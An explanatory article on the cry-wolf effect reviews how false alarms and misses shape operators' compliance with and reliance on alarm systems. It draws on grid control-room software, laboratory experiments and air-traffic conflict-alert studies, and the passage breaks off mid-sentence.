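# The Cry-Wolf Effect and the Credibility of Machine-Learning Advisories in Grid Control Rooms

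## What are false alarms, misses, compliance and reliance in a grid control room?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after experiencing many false ones. Alarm systems can also miss real events, and people who notice this stop assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. Both problems matter in electricity grid control rooms, where staff have long used software that warns of possible failures and developers now propose adding machine learning. A learned advisory is a machine-learning tool that warns a grid operator or recommends an action but leaves the decision to the operator. Whether operators keep heeding such a tool depends partly on how often it errs and whether its errors are false alarms or misses.

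### The control room and its software

A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines and substations in one area. North America has 180 of these organisations, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review of control-room practice from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Eighteen reliability coordinators oversee wider regions and can give the transmission operators orders. The people on shift, also called operators, keep voltages and power flows within limits. They do most of this manually, by switching lines and voltage-control equipment in and out of service, having power stations raise or lower their output and, as a last resort, cutting off customers.

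The limits matter because protective relays disconnect a line that carries too much power. Its load then shifts to other lines, which may overload and be disconnected too, and a chain of these disconnections can black out a region. Operators therefore have to prepare for failures before they happen, and they depend on two programs to do so.

The state estimator computes the grid's present condition from a network model and imperfect measurements. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid standards, defines the estimator's output in *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) as the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus, a node where lines and equipment meet. Contingency analysis uses this result to calculate what would happen if the grid lost a given line, transformer or generator. The program removes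 one element from the model, solves for the new flows and voltages, checks them against the limits, then repeats this for the next element. One run can cover more than 9,000 cases for a territory as large as the Western Interconnection. NERC's standards require an assessment of present and potential conditions at least every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities make one every five minutes.

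In one example from a synthetic training grid, three lines run in parallel. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An operator can work out mentally that if either line trips, the other will have to carry about 140% of its limit. Contingency analysis gives a figure of 134.8%. Nothing on the grid exceeds a limit before either line trips, but the software labels the contingency "harmful", as it does any contingency that would break a limit.

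A machine-learning advisory might add its own warnings. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), a software agent running a simulated grid can call for the human operator's attention, and each call uses up part of a limited attention budget. An advisory might instead rank risks. There are far too many combinations of simultaneous failures to calculate them all in full, and *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) addresses how to choose a short list for full calculation without dropping the severe ones. A ranking with a cut-off works as an alarm system because operators get no warning about risks below the cut-off. An advisory might also recommend actions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, envisages language models that review sensor data and suggest adjustments,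 up to cutting off load in an emergency.

That last item is a possible use. The machine learning that ERCOT described as in service made forecasts, such as of battery charge. In 2024 Anderson and colleagues judged that utilities had put few, if any, machine-learning contingency tools into control rooms, because the grid's layout keeps changing, which makes it hard to create valid training data. Grid companies also do not present these tools as replacements for the operator. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, wrote that autonomous operation was not being considered and that the operator's discretion was "more important than ever".

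### Four outcomes and four rates

An alarm can sound or stay silent when conditions are dangerous (a hit or a miss) and when they are safe (a false alarm or a correct silence). *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) reports counts of all four outcomes for a screening program on a 73-bus test grid. The program examined combinations of an operating condition, a line fault and a protection equipment failure, and flagged those that might cut off customers' supply. Full simulations showed which combinations would actually do so. The program used physical formulas, not machine learning, and its flags went to a computer, but the arithmetic is the same for any alarm.

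| | Dangerous condition | Safe condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3,400 hits | 62,400 false alarms | 65,800 |
| Silence | 85 misses | 77,800 correct silences | 77,885 |
| Total | 3,485 | 140,200 | 143,685 |

Two of the standard measures are calculated from the columns. The hit rate is the share of dangerous conditions for which the tool raises an alarm, which is 3,400 / 3,485, or 97.6%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe conditions for which it raises an alarm, which is 62,400 / 140,200, or 44.5%.

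The rows give two more measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, here 3,400 / 65,800, or 5.2%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct, here 77,800 / 77,885, or 99.9%.

The false alarm rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. Both count the same 62,400 false alarms, but the first divides them by all safe conditions and the second by all alarms. The screen gave a false alarm on 44.5% of safe conditions, and 94.8% of its alarms were false. These figures differ so much because the base rate, the share of all assessed conditions that are dangerous, was only 2.4%. For a given hit rate and false alarm rate, the PPV falls as danger becomes rarer. A high NPV can also mislead when danger is rare, since a tool that never raised an alarm would have had an NPV of 97.6% on these cases.

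A vendor will usually quote the column figures (hit rate and false alarm rate), which describe the tool, but operators experience the row figures (PPV and NPV). Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators can form a more or less accurate picture of PPV and NPV from experience, but not of the hit rate and false alarm rate. This seems right for a control room, where an operator sees each alarm and often learns what caused it. To work out the false alarm rate, the operator would also have to count every safe condition that raised no alarm.

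### Moving the threshold and improving the tool

Most alarm systems compute a continuous quantity and sound when it crosses a threshold. One quantity that Sabot and colleagues used in their screen was the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before generators fall out of step with one another. They added a safety margin of 50 milliseconds, so a fault that the protection equipment clears in 200 milliseconds passed as safe on this test only if the estimated critical time exceeded 250. They preferred false alarms to misses because a false alarm led to an unnecessary simulation, while a miss left a real danger out of their estimate.

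They then tried smaller margins. The screen missed 4.0% of the total risk (each danger weighted by its frequency and consequences) with the 50-millisecond margin, 9.3% with no margin, and 16.6% with a margin of minus 20 milliseconds. But the program sent fewer cases for simulation, and the whole study ran 3.5 times as fast as it would have without screening, compared with 1.9 times as fast at the cautious setting.

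Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such choices, separates the placing of the threshold from the tool's ability to tell danger from safety. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. Then

- discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the counts in the table, d′ is about 2.1 and c is about −0.9. The negative c means that the tool is quick to raise an alarm. Suppose the designers wanted a false alarm rate of 10% and could only move the threshold. If the scores for safe and dangerous conditions follow bell curves of equal width, as the simple form of the theory assumes, the hit rate would fall to about 80% and misses would rise from 85 to roughly 710. Keeping the hit rate at 97.6% with a false alarm rate of 10% would take a d′ of about 3.25, which requires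 better measurements or a better model because moving the threshold doesn't change d′. Sabot and colleagues also conclude that they need better stability indicators to gain speed without missing more risk.

Their preference for false alarms made sense because the alarms went to a computer, which runs the sixty-thousandth unnecessary simulation the same way it runs the first.

### How people respond to alarms and to silence

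Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways a person can depend on a warning system, using the example of a cockpit indicator for carburettor ice, which can stop an aircraft engine. Compliance is responding as directed when an alarm sounds, and reliance is refraining from action or checking while the system is silent. A person can do one without the other. In a control room, an operator complies by changing the output of power stations because contingency analysis reports a harmful case, and relies by skipping their own study because no alert has appeared.

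For someone who knew the figures and weighed costs, compliance should depend on PPV and reliance on NPV. It pays to comply when

PPV × harm avoided > (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless response.

The screen in the table produced about 18 false alarms for every hit, so complying with every alarm would be worthwhile if leaving a danger unattended were more than about 18 times as bad as responding needlessly. Its silence was wrong about once in 900 times, so double-checking every silence would be worthwhile only if missing a danger were more than about 900 times as bad as making a check. Both calculations assume that the response or check always works. Real operators have no such table, and experiments suggest that they do not judge alarms and silences entirely separately, because false alarms can weaken reliance as well as compliance.

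Measuring compliance takes care, because people may have other reasons for doing what an alarm suggests. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), compared each person's threshold for declaring a threat after an alert with their threshold when the system gave no cues. By that measure, a person shows no compliance if an alert makes them no readier to declare a threat. Similarly, if a grid operator has already spotted an overload and then acts as an advisory recommends, the agreement recorded in the log is little evidence of whether the operator would have followed the advisory alone.

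The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance in which people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after experiencing false ones. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy, and researchers usually credit its use for alarms to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* appeared in 1984. Many later experiments describe an alarm system by its "reliability", which often means its PPV. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, for instance, reliabilities of 25, 50 and 75% are the percentages of alarms that were true.

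An operator may respond slowly to an alarm because they are cross-checking it, not because they have lost trust in it. Cross-checking means comparing the alarm with other data before deciding how to respond, and control rooms usually have such data at hand. Manzey and colleagues treat it as a separate choice from complying with the alarm or ignoring it.

### Three complaints under one name

When operators say that contingency analysis gives false alarms, they may mean that it calculated wrongly. The model may have the wrong status for a switch or the wrong impedance for a line. Sometimes the calculation for a contingency does not converge, which can reflect a modelling error or a real prospect of voltage collapse. Anderson and colleagues describe operators telephoning an engineer to find out which. An alarm raised by a wrong calculation is a false alarm in the table's sense if the condition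 was in fact safe. Wrong calculations can also produce misses. Ordinary contingency analysis assumes that the grid passes smoothly between states, and it generally treats equipment that would trip next as still in service, so it can miss an outage that would set off a cascade.

Operators may also use "false alarm" for a nuisance alarm, one that is technically correct but needs no action. Contingency analysis marks a case as "potentially harmful" once loading would reach 95% of a rating, and operators judge whether to intervene even when voltage or thermal limits are actually violated. For example, a tool may warn late in the evening, as demand is falling, that an outage would push a line slightly above its rating. This warning is a hit if the tool is scored on limit violations but a false alarm if it is scored on the need for action, so the two methods give different PPVs for the same tool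 on the same night. A quoted PPV therefore means little without the definition of danger used to calculate it.

The remaining complaint is about correct warnings of outages that never happen. In the example of the parallel lines, both lines may stay in service all day, and the warning would still be true. Contingency analysis shows only that if one line trips, the other will exceed its limit, and a day without a trip does not test that claim. A trip with no overload would refute it, as would a recalculation from better data. Acting on the warning makes the record even harder to interpret, because an operator who lowers the flow on the lines removes the overload the software had calculated. A learned advisory that forecast a trip within the hour would be a different kind of claim, because an hour without one would count against it.

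To an operator on shift, though, a wrong calculation can feel much the same as a correct warning about an outage that never happened, because in both cases an alert appeared and nothing followed. If operators' willingness to respond depends on that experience rather than on whether the alert was correct, even an error-free contingency analysis could cause the cry-wolf effect.

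## What do laboratory experiments show about false alarms and misses?

### Two faulty aids compared

It is hard to learn from accidents whether false alarms or misses do more harm, because nobody controls how often a real alarm system errs. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) controlled the error rate in a laboratory experiment, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Their 32 participants, students at the University of Illinois, did two jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a box, and they watched a gauge for system failures. The gauge showed thousands on a bar and hundreds on a needle. The students had to combine the two and check the result against a safe range given on the display, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. If the reading was outside the range, the system had failed and they had to press a key as fast as possible.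 The researchers paid bonuses for performance and told the students to give both jobs equal priority.

After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed on half of them. One group had no help. The other three had a synthesised voice that was meant to speak when the gauge failed. For one group, the voice was always right. For another, it spoke at every failure but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the last, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was correct.

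| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Response time to a true alarm | 0.91 s (failure, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' own d′ for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
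| Tracking error (higher is worse) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

In the false-alarm condition, 40 of the 72 alarms were true, a PPV of 56%. Students with this aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, and also with 35% of the false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were reading the gauge themselves before pressing the key, so the cry-wolf effect here appeared far more as delay than as refusal. These students were also worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03).

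Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds and agreed with all of them. Misses did reduce reliance. When the aid missed a failure, the students accepted its silence only 5% of the time, so they must have been watching the gauge continually. They also overrode the aid's silence on 18% of trials when it was correct. Their accuracy on the gauge still did not differ significantly from that of the unaided group.

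The report's main claim rests on the tracking results, which first need a correction. The text gives the mean error as 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with none, yet says the perfect aid may have improved tracking. Higher error means worse tracking, so the two numbers are almost certainly transposed, and the table above shows them the other way round. (The difference was marginal, at p = .07.) Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only in the seconds before a failure or alarm, so the figures reflect how students divided their attention while the aid was silent. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Yet they tracked much worse than users of the perfect aid, even on trials with no failure and no alarm, and no better than users of the aid with misses. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had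 damaged reliance as well as compliance, and were therefore more harmful than misses.

This alarm was extremely bad, however. It sounded on 90% of trials, and when it did, the chance of a failure was only 56%, compared with 50% overall. Failures were also far more common than danger is on a grid. At the 2.4% base rate of the grid screening program described earlier, an alarm with the same hit rate and false alarm rate would have a PPV of about 3%. The experiment shows that people can do worse with a poor alarm than with none, but it provides little evidence about how bad an alarm must be to do harm.

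### Slower responses and fewer of them

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) tested warnings at several levels of PPV. Participants responded to the warnings while doing a background tracking task, with bonuses and penalties that encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses. Response times were short when PPV was high and mostly long when it was low. In the middle-to-low range they fell into two clusters, one quick and one slow, so people seem to have switched between two ways of responding instead of slowing down gradually. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, most responses were quick at PPVs of 39% and above, and most were slow at 25%.

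Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs they had set. Someone who delays responding to a warning because three out of four are false may be doing what the incentives reward. A slow response need not be a lapse of attention, and it would be wrong to expect that urging people to respond faster will fix the delay while the PPV and the incentives stay the same.

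In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. The experiment came from Bliss's 1993 doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, which also reports that more urgent alarms and a harder main task changed response rates modestly.

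Probability matching is a poor strategy for a person who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Answering every alarm gives the right response 75% of the time. Answering a random three quarters of them gives it only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. With a PPV of 25% the figure for matching is again 62.5%, whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. The damage to safety is worse at low PPVs, since the true alarms go unanswered at the same rate as the false. With the grid screen's PPV of 5.2%, a person who matched and had nothing else to go on would answer about one alarm in twenty, and the screen and the person together would catch only about 5% of the dangers.

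Manzey and colleagues questioned how common matching is. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies, and about six times a minute they decided whether a container of product should pass or go back for rework. A red or green light showed an automatic detector's verdict on each container, which the students could not check. Correct decisions earned two points, and errors of either kind lost two. Every group's detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Only the base rate of bad containers differed between groups, from about 5% to about 82%, which gave PPVs of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Before the main trials, the students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the detector's actual hits, misses and errors.

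By the second block of trials, students answered only about 16% of alarms at the lowest PPV and almost all of them at the two highest. The group averages for PPVs up to 50% looked like nearly perfect probability matching, but individual students responded quite differently. Of the 35 students who worked with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered practically all. The 16 who answered some mostly responded more often than matching would predict, for instance to 66% of alarms when half were true. At PPVs of 70 and 90%, 16 of 21 students answered nearly everything.

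A group average can make it look as if everyone discounts the alarm a little when some people have come to ignore it completely. This matters in a control room because a shift may consist of one or two people, and an average over many shifts would not describe any of them.

Whether people can check the alarms may partly explain why Bliss and colleagues found so few all-or-none responders and Manzey and colleagues so many. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own experiments, covering PPVs of 50 to 75%, in which at most 12% of participants used an all-or-none strategy when they could check the alarms and up to 52% did when they could not. The explicit table of error rates may also have pushed students towards the strategy that scored best. When both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, responding to alarms scores better than ignoring them only if PPV is above 50%. Response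 rates jumped between PPVs of 50 and 70%, roughly as expected from these payoffs. Getty's participants, under different payoffs, switched somewhere between 25 and 39%. These switching points are not fixed properties of human trust, and the switching point should be lower than either in a control room where missing an overload is far worse than wasting a minute. In Manzey and colleagues' second and third experiments, people could check the alarms and hardly anyone ignored them outright, but the fourth found that the workload from other tasks affected this result.

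Apart from PPV, it also matters whether people can see why a warning sounded. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator, some of them with a collision warning that sounded 17 times and was needed five times, a PPV of 29%. For one group, the 12 unneeded warnings came at random. For another, they came with a visible event that a cautious algorithm might treat as a hazard, such as another car parking. The random warnings reduced trust and compliance, while the understandable ones fostered both in later events. In the terms used earlier, the first group received false alarms and the second received something closer to nuisance alarms, a difference that would have been hidden if both were counted as errors. Operators may likewise trust and follow a learned advisory more than its PPV suggests if they can trace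 its unneeded warnings to a cause such as a heavily loaded line, and less if they can't see a cause.

Some experiments found no effect of accuracy. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether the sounds were mostly right or mostly wrong. The paper cites other simulator studies that found similar compliance across different false alarm rates.

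### Do false alarms weaken reliance too?

Nobody in this literature seriously disputes that false alarms can reduce compliance, but researchers disagree about whether they also reduce reliance, as Dixon and colleagues concluded. Meyer, who first suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), later argued that compliance and reliance should be independent for anyone who uses the information properly. If people behaved that way, designers could set a low threshold, accept a loss of compliance, and still count on operators to leave the system alone while it was quiet.

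Manzey and colleagues' first experiment supports independence. In the groups where 50, 70 or 90% of red lights were wrong, every student still accepted the green lights, which were right at least 86% of the time. Students began to override green lights only in the groups where more of those lights were wrong. But the students could not inspect a container, so they could act on distrust of a green light only by sending the container for rework blindly, which would usually have lost them points. Dixon's students could show distrust by glancing at a gauge, which is a much more sensitive measure. An operator who doubted a quiet screen would also be more likely to check it, by running an extra study or looking at the voltages.

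A cockpit experiment also points towards independence, at least in its practical outcome. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while an alert warned of approaching aircraft. One group of 12 had a simple on-off alert that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters, and another group of 12 had one that made 16 false alarms and four misses. The second group tracked better (a mean error of 245 against 274) and detected conflicts far more accurately, though under some conditions it took about a second longer to respond. Wickens and Colcombe inferred from the better tracking that the pilots could rely more on silence. That is reasonable, but the benefit of fewer misses could have hidden some harm from the extra false alarms. They also warned against extending the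 result to much lower thresholds, because about 70% of the second group's alerts were true and in many real systems the share is well below half.

Researchers have cited one eye-tracking experiment both for and against the view that misses and false alarms affect people's behaviour independently. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave people flying a simulated drone a monitoring aid that was right 60% of the time. Misses drew participants' eyes away from their other task, and false alarms made them slower to look at the monitored system when an alert sounded. Both results fit the independence view, and Wickens and colleagues presented them that way in their summary. Reviewing the experiment a year later, Dixon and colleagues noted that with many false alarms, participants also spent more time looking at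 the raw data and less at their other tasks, which should have happened only with misses. Participants in these earlier drone experiments typically met only two or three errors of a given kind, too few to settle the matter, so Dixon and colleagues had designed an experiment with 32.

The most serious objection to their result is that one faulty aid had an NPV of exactly 100% and the other a PPV of exactly 100%. If an aid never gives a false alarm, every alarm is correct, and misses give people no reason to doubt one. The finding that misses don't reduce compliance might therefore be due to the perfect PPV. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and said whether a 3 was present, which it was half the time. In two of the four blocks, a red or green cue appeared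 first. For two groups the PPV was 75% or 95% while the NPV stayed at 90%, and for the other two the NPV was 75% or 95% while the PPV stayed at 90%.

The asymmetry persisted. Changing the NPV made no significant difference to compliance, but changing the PPV made a large difference to reliance. With a PPV of 95%, the students relaxed when they saw the green cue. With a PPV of 75%, they showed no reliance on it, although it was right 90% of the time in both groups. The published values imply that the aid with the lower PPV caught about 92% of targets and the other about 89%, so the students relied less on the aid that missed slightly fewer targets. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), the later journal version, reports the same pattern in behaviour but no such cross-effect in the students' subjective estimates. False alarms apparently made the students act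 more warily without distorting their estimates.

None of the proposed explanations for this is fully satisfactory. Dixon and colleagues suggested that a spoken alarm seizes attention, and their false-alarm group heard 72 alarms while the perfect-aid group heard 40. But they measured tracking before the alarm on each trial, so the disruption would have had to carry over from earlier trials. They also suggested that students were looking at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. They doubted this because responses were slow when the alarm came, but it is more plausible than they allowed. An alarm sounded on nine trials out of ten, nearly half the alarms were false, and the gauge was hard to read, so students might well have watched the gauge even if they trusted that silence meant nothing was wrong. If so, some of what looks like lost reliance in that experiment was preparation for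 checking the next alarm against the gauge.

Another of their suggestions was that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they lower people's trust in the whole system. Wiczorek and colleagues showed students a cue on every trial and told them after each one whether they had been right, which makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Omnicuris, a medical-education company, summarises a drone simulation in which misses and false alarms lowered trust about equally once they were equally noticeable. They still had separate effects on behaviour, with more compliance when the system tended to miss and more reliance when it tended to give false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggested that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any sign that a system is faulty would make them check for problems even when it gives no alarm. They cite an experiment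 by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in PPV.

The statistical analysis in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* indicated that false alarms reduced compliance by reducing trust, but the evidence favoured the view that trust did not explain the link between misses and reliance. People may check a system that misses things because they need to, however much they trust it. These results complicate the assumption, common to much of this research, that compliance and reliance are two kinds of trust.

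On balance, the evidence suggests that false alarms also affect reliance to some extent. Wiczorek and colleagues' design is the cleanest, and it answered the objection most likely to explain the effect away. The size of the effect in skilled work is much less certain. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, the closest to trained operators in these comparisons, performed better overall with the lower alarm threshold.

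### The 70% estimate

Designers most often use 70% as the minimum reliability for an aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) re-examined for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored each comparison as +1 if the aid significantly helped, −1 if it significantly hurt and 0 if it did neither, with a few scores of ±2, and fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt than to help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cites the figure, as a critical threshold of 70 to 75%.

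Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of the crude scores, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The crossing point was similar, at 0.65, but its 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. All the comparisons in which the aid made performance worse came from two studies by one research group using similar tasks, and one of these was Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment. Without those two studies, the line would have had no crossing point. The 70% figure is therefore a rough average that depends heavily on a few experiments, not a level at which aids suddenly become harmful.

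There is also the question of what is 70%. In both analyses reliability means the share of all cases that the aid classified correctly:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases.

PPV ignores the trials on which an aid stays silent. The two faulty aids in the gauge experiment were each right on 48 of 80 trials, a reliability of 60%, but one had a PPV of 56% and the other 100%, and they affected people differently. Rein and colleagues looked for a PPV below which aids did harm and found no statistically reliable relationship between PPV and benefit. In one visual search study in their set, an aid with a PPV of 23% helped considerably. The studies' tasks differed so much that this is weak evidence against an effect of PPV, but it does mean that we cannot derive a minimum PPV from the 70% figure.

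The measure becomes almost meaningless for rare events, because correct silences far outnumber all other outcomes. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their estimate to software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on course to come too close. The same software's reliability was above the whole confidence interval if they counted every pair of aircraft that had passed at a moderate distance without a warning as a correct silence, and below the interval if they counted no correct silences.

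The grid screen classified 81,200 of 143,685 cases correctly, a reliability of 56.5%, which would put it among the aids that do more harm than good. A tool that never raised an alarm would again score 97.6%. If engineers cut the screen's false alarm rate to 10% and kept the same hit rate, its reliability would rise to 90%, well above any version of the threshold, but four out of five of its alarms would still be false.

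## Why do some operators keep responding to alarms that are often false?

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Software there projects the paths of aircraft on radar and raises a conflict alert when two seem about to come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined the radar tracks around 495 alerts from live traffic at American en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered ones were true, or that these controllers responded more slowly. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route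 Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and adds that more false alerts were not associated with more losses of separation between aircraft.

However, these alerts were much better than those of many warning systems. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%, which means PPVs of 42% to 72%. Getty's participants also responded quickly at PPVs in this range. The controllers' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the slow responses in the gauge experiment or with probability matching. Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could also have missed a modest effect.

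Their explanation is that controllers watch the traffic continuously and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. An alert about a conflict that a controller has already resolved needs no response, and a false alert does little harm if the controller can see that the aircraft will pass safely.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched alerts with voice recordings to find out what controllers had done and when. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. In a sample of 607 conflict alerts, controllers did not respond to 62% of those at en route centres and 44% of those at facilities nearer airports.

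Most of that probably wasn't a cry-wolf effect, although it looks like a severe one. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts were on military, training or other special flights, many of which controllers had coordinated beforehand. Nearly a third of the en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, while a controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to react. When controllers did respond, they had done so before the alert began for 67% of the aircraft concerned. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep aircraft properly separated.

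Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that up to 87% of en route conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. The figure matches the share with no response plus the share for which the response had come first:

62% + (38% × 67%) ≈ 87%.

The equivalent figure near airports was 81%. These estimates are much higher than the later study's 45%, probably because their count of useless alerts includes those for real conflicts the controller already knew about.

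Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the algorithms. The FAA report's case for harm rests largely on research in other fields and on the 70% reliability threshold, which does not apply to a share of alerts. The report had no direct evidence that nuisance alerts had made these controllers less responsive, though one finding could be a sign of it. When controllers first responded after an alert rather than before it, they typically took about 80 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. The later study supports this explanation, since distrust should have made controllers slowest where false alerts were most common, and it didn't.

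Neither study can rule out rare failures. Even if all 1,573 alerts were independent, a record with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 500, and the incidents that led to the FAA report suggest that the rate is not zero.

The later study also had an exception. When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers were more willing to leave the aircraft alone while the alerting system was silent (higher reliance) and less willing to act when it sounded (lower compliance). They therefore made the least use of alerts about the conflicts that were hardest to see for themselves, where alerts should be most useful.

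In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li of Cranfield University studied a much less reliable alarm. They examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from West African upper airspace in 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found two that were valid, so 99.4% were false (the paper misprints this as 99.9% and 99.99%) and the PPV was 0.6%. In 229 cases the software had detected a single aircraft twice, once by radar and once from the aircraft's own position broadcasts, and had warned of a collision as if there were two aircraft.

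Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they inhibited them because there were so many. The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared in only a minority, even though the PPV was so low that probability matching would mean ignoring almost every alert. It helped that the controllers had other alarms that were accurate and gave earlier notice of conflicts, and that the false alerts came only about once a day. Checking still had drawbacks, since 73% reported a higher workload and 38% a poorer grasp of the traffic situation. However, the survey relies on what controllers say they do, and two valid alerts are far too few to show whether they would miss a real one.

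### What happens when people can check an alarm

Controllers differ from students in training, responsibility and much else, so the field studies cannot show that controllers keep responding because they can check alarms. Manzey and colleagues isolated that factor in their second experiment. They used the same simulated chemical plant in which many students had ignored nearly every alarm at low PPVs, but let 80 new students inspect a container before deciding what to do with it. To do so, a student opened a menu, waited for a heat image and judged it. This took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the other task. The image always showed the container's true state.

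Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 10% to 70%, and students acted on most alarms without checking only at 90%. Among the 32 students with PPVs of 10 or 30%, two ignored more than half of the alarms by the second block of trials, and nobody ignored more than 90%. The students whose alarms were most often false made the best decisions about them, getting 98% right at a PPV of 10% compared with 82% at a PPV of 70%, because they checked nearly every alarm while the others trusted more of them without checking.

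The researchers had expected less checking at both extremes, since an alarm that is 90% likely to be false leaves no more uncertainty than one that is 90% likely to be true. Instead, students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although they lost two points for either error. The students may have taken the story about running a chemical plant seriously. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people find it easier to excuse an error made by following an aid than one made by ignoring it.

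Manzey and colleagues call this habit "over-checking", and the points in the experiment give a rough idea of its cost. For PPVs up to 50%, the average gain from checking an alarm instead of ignoring it was

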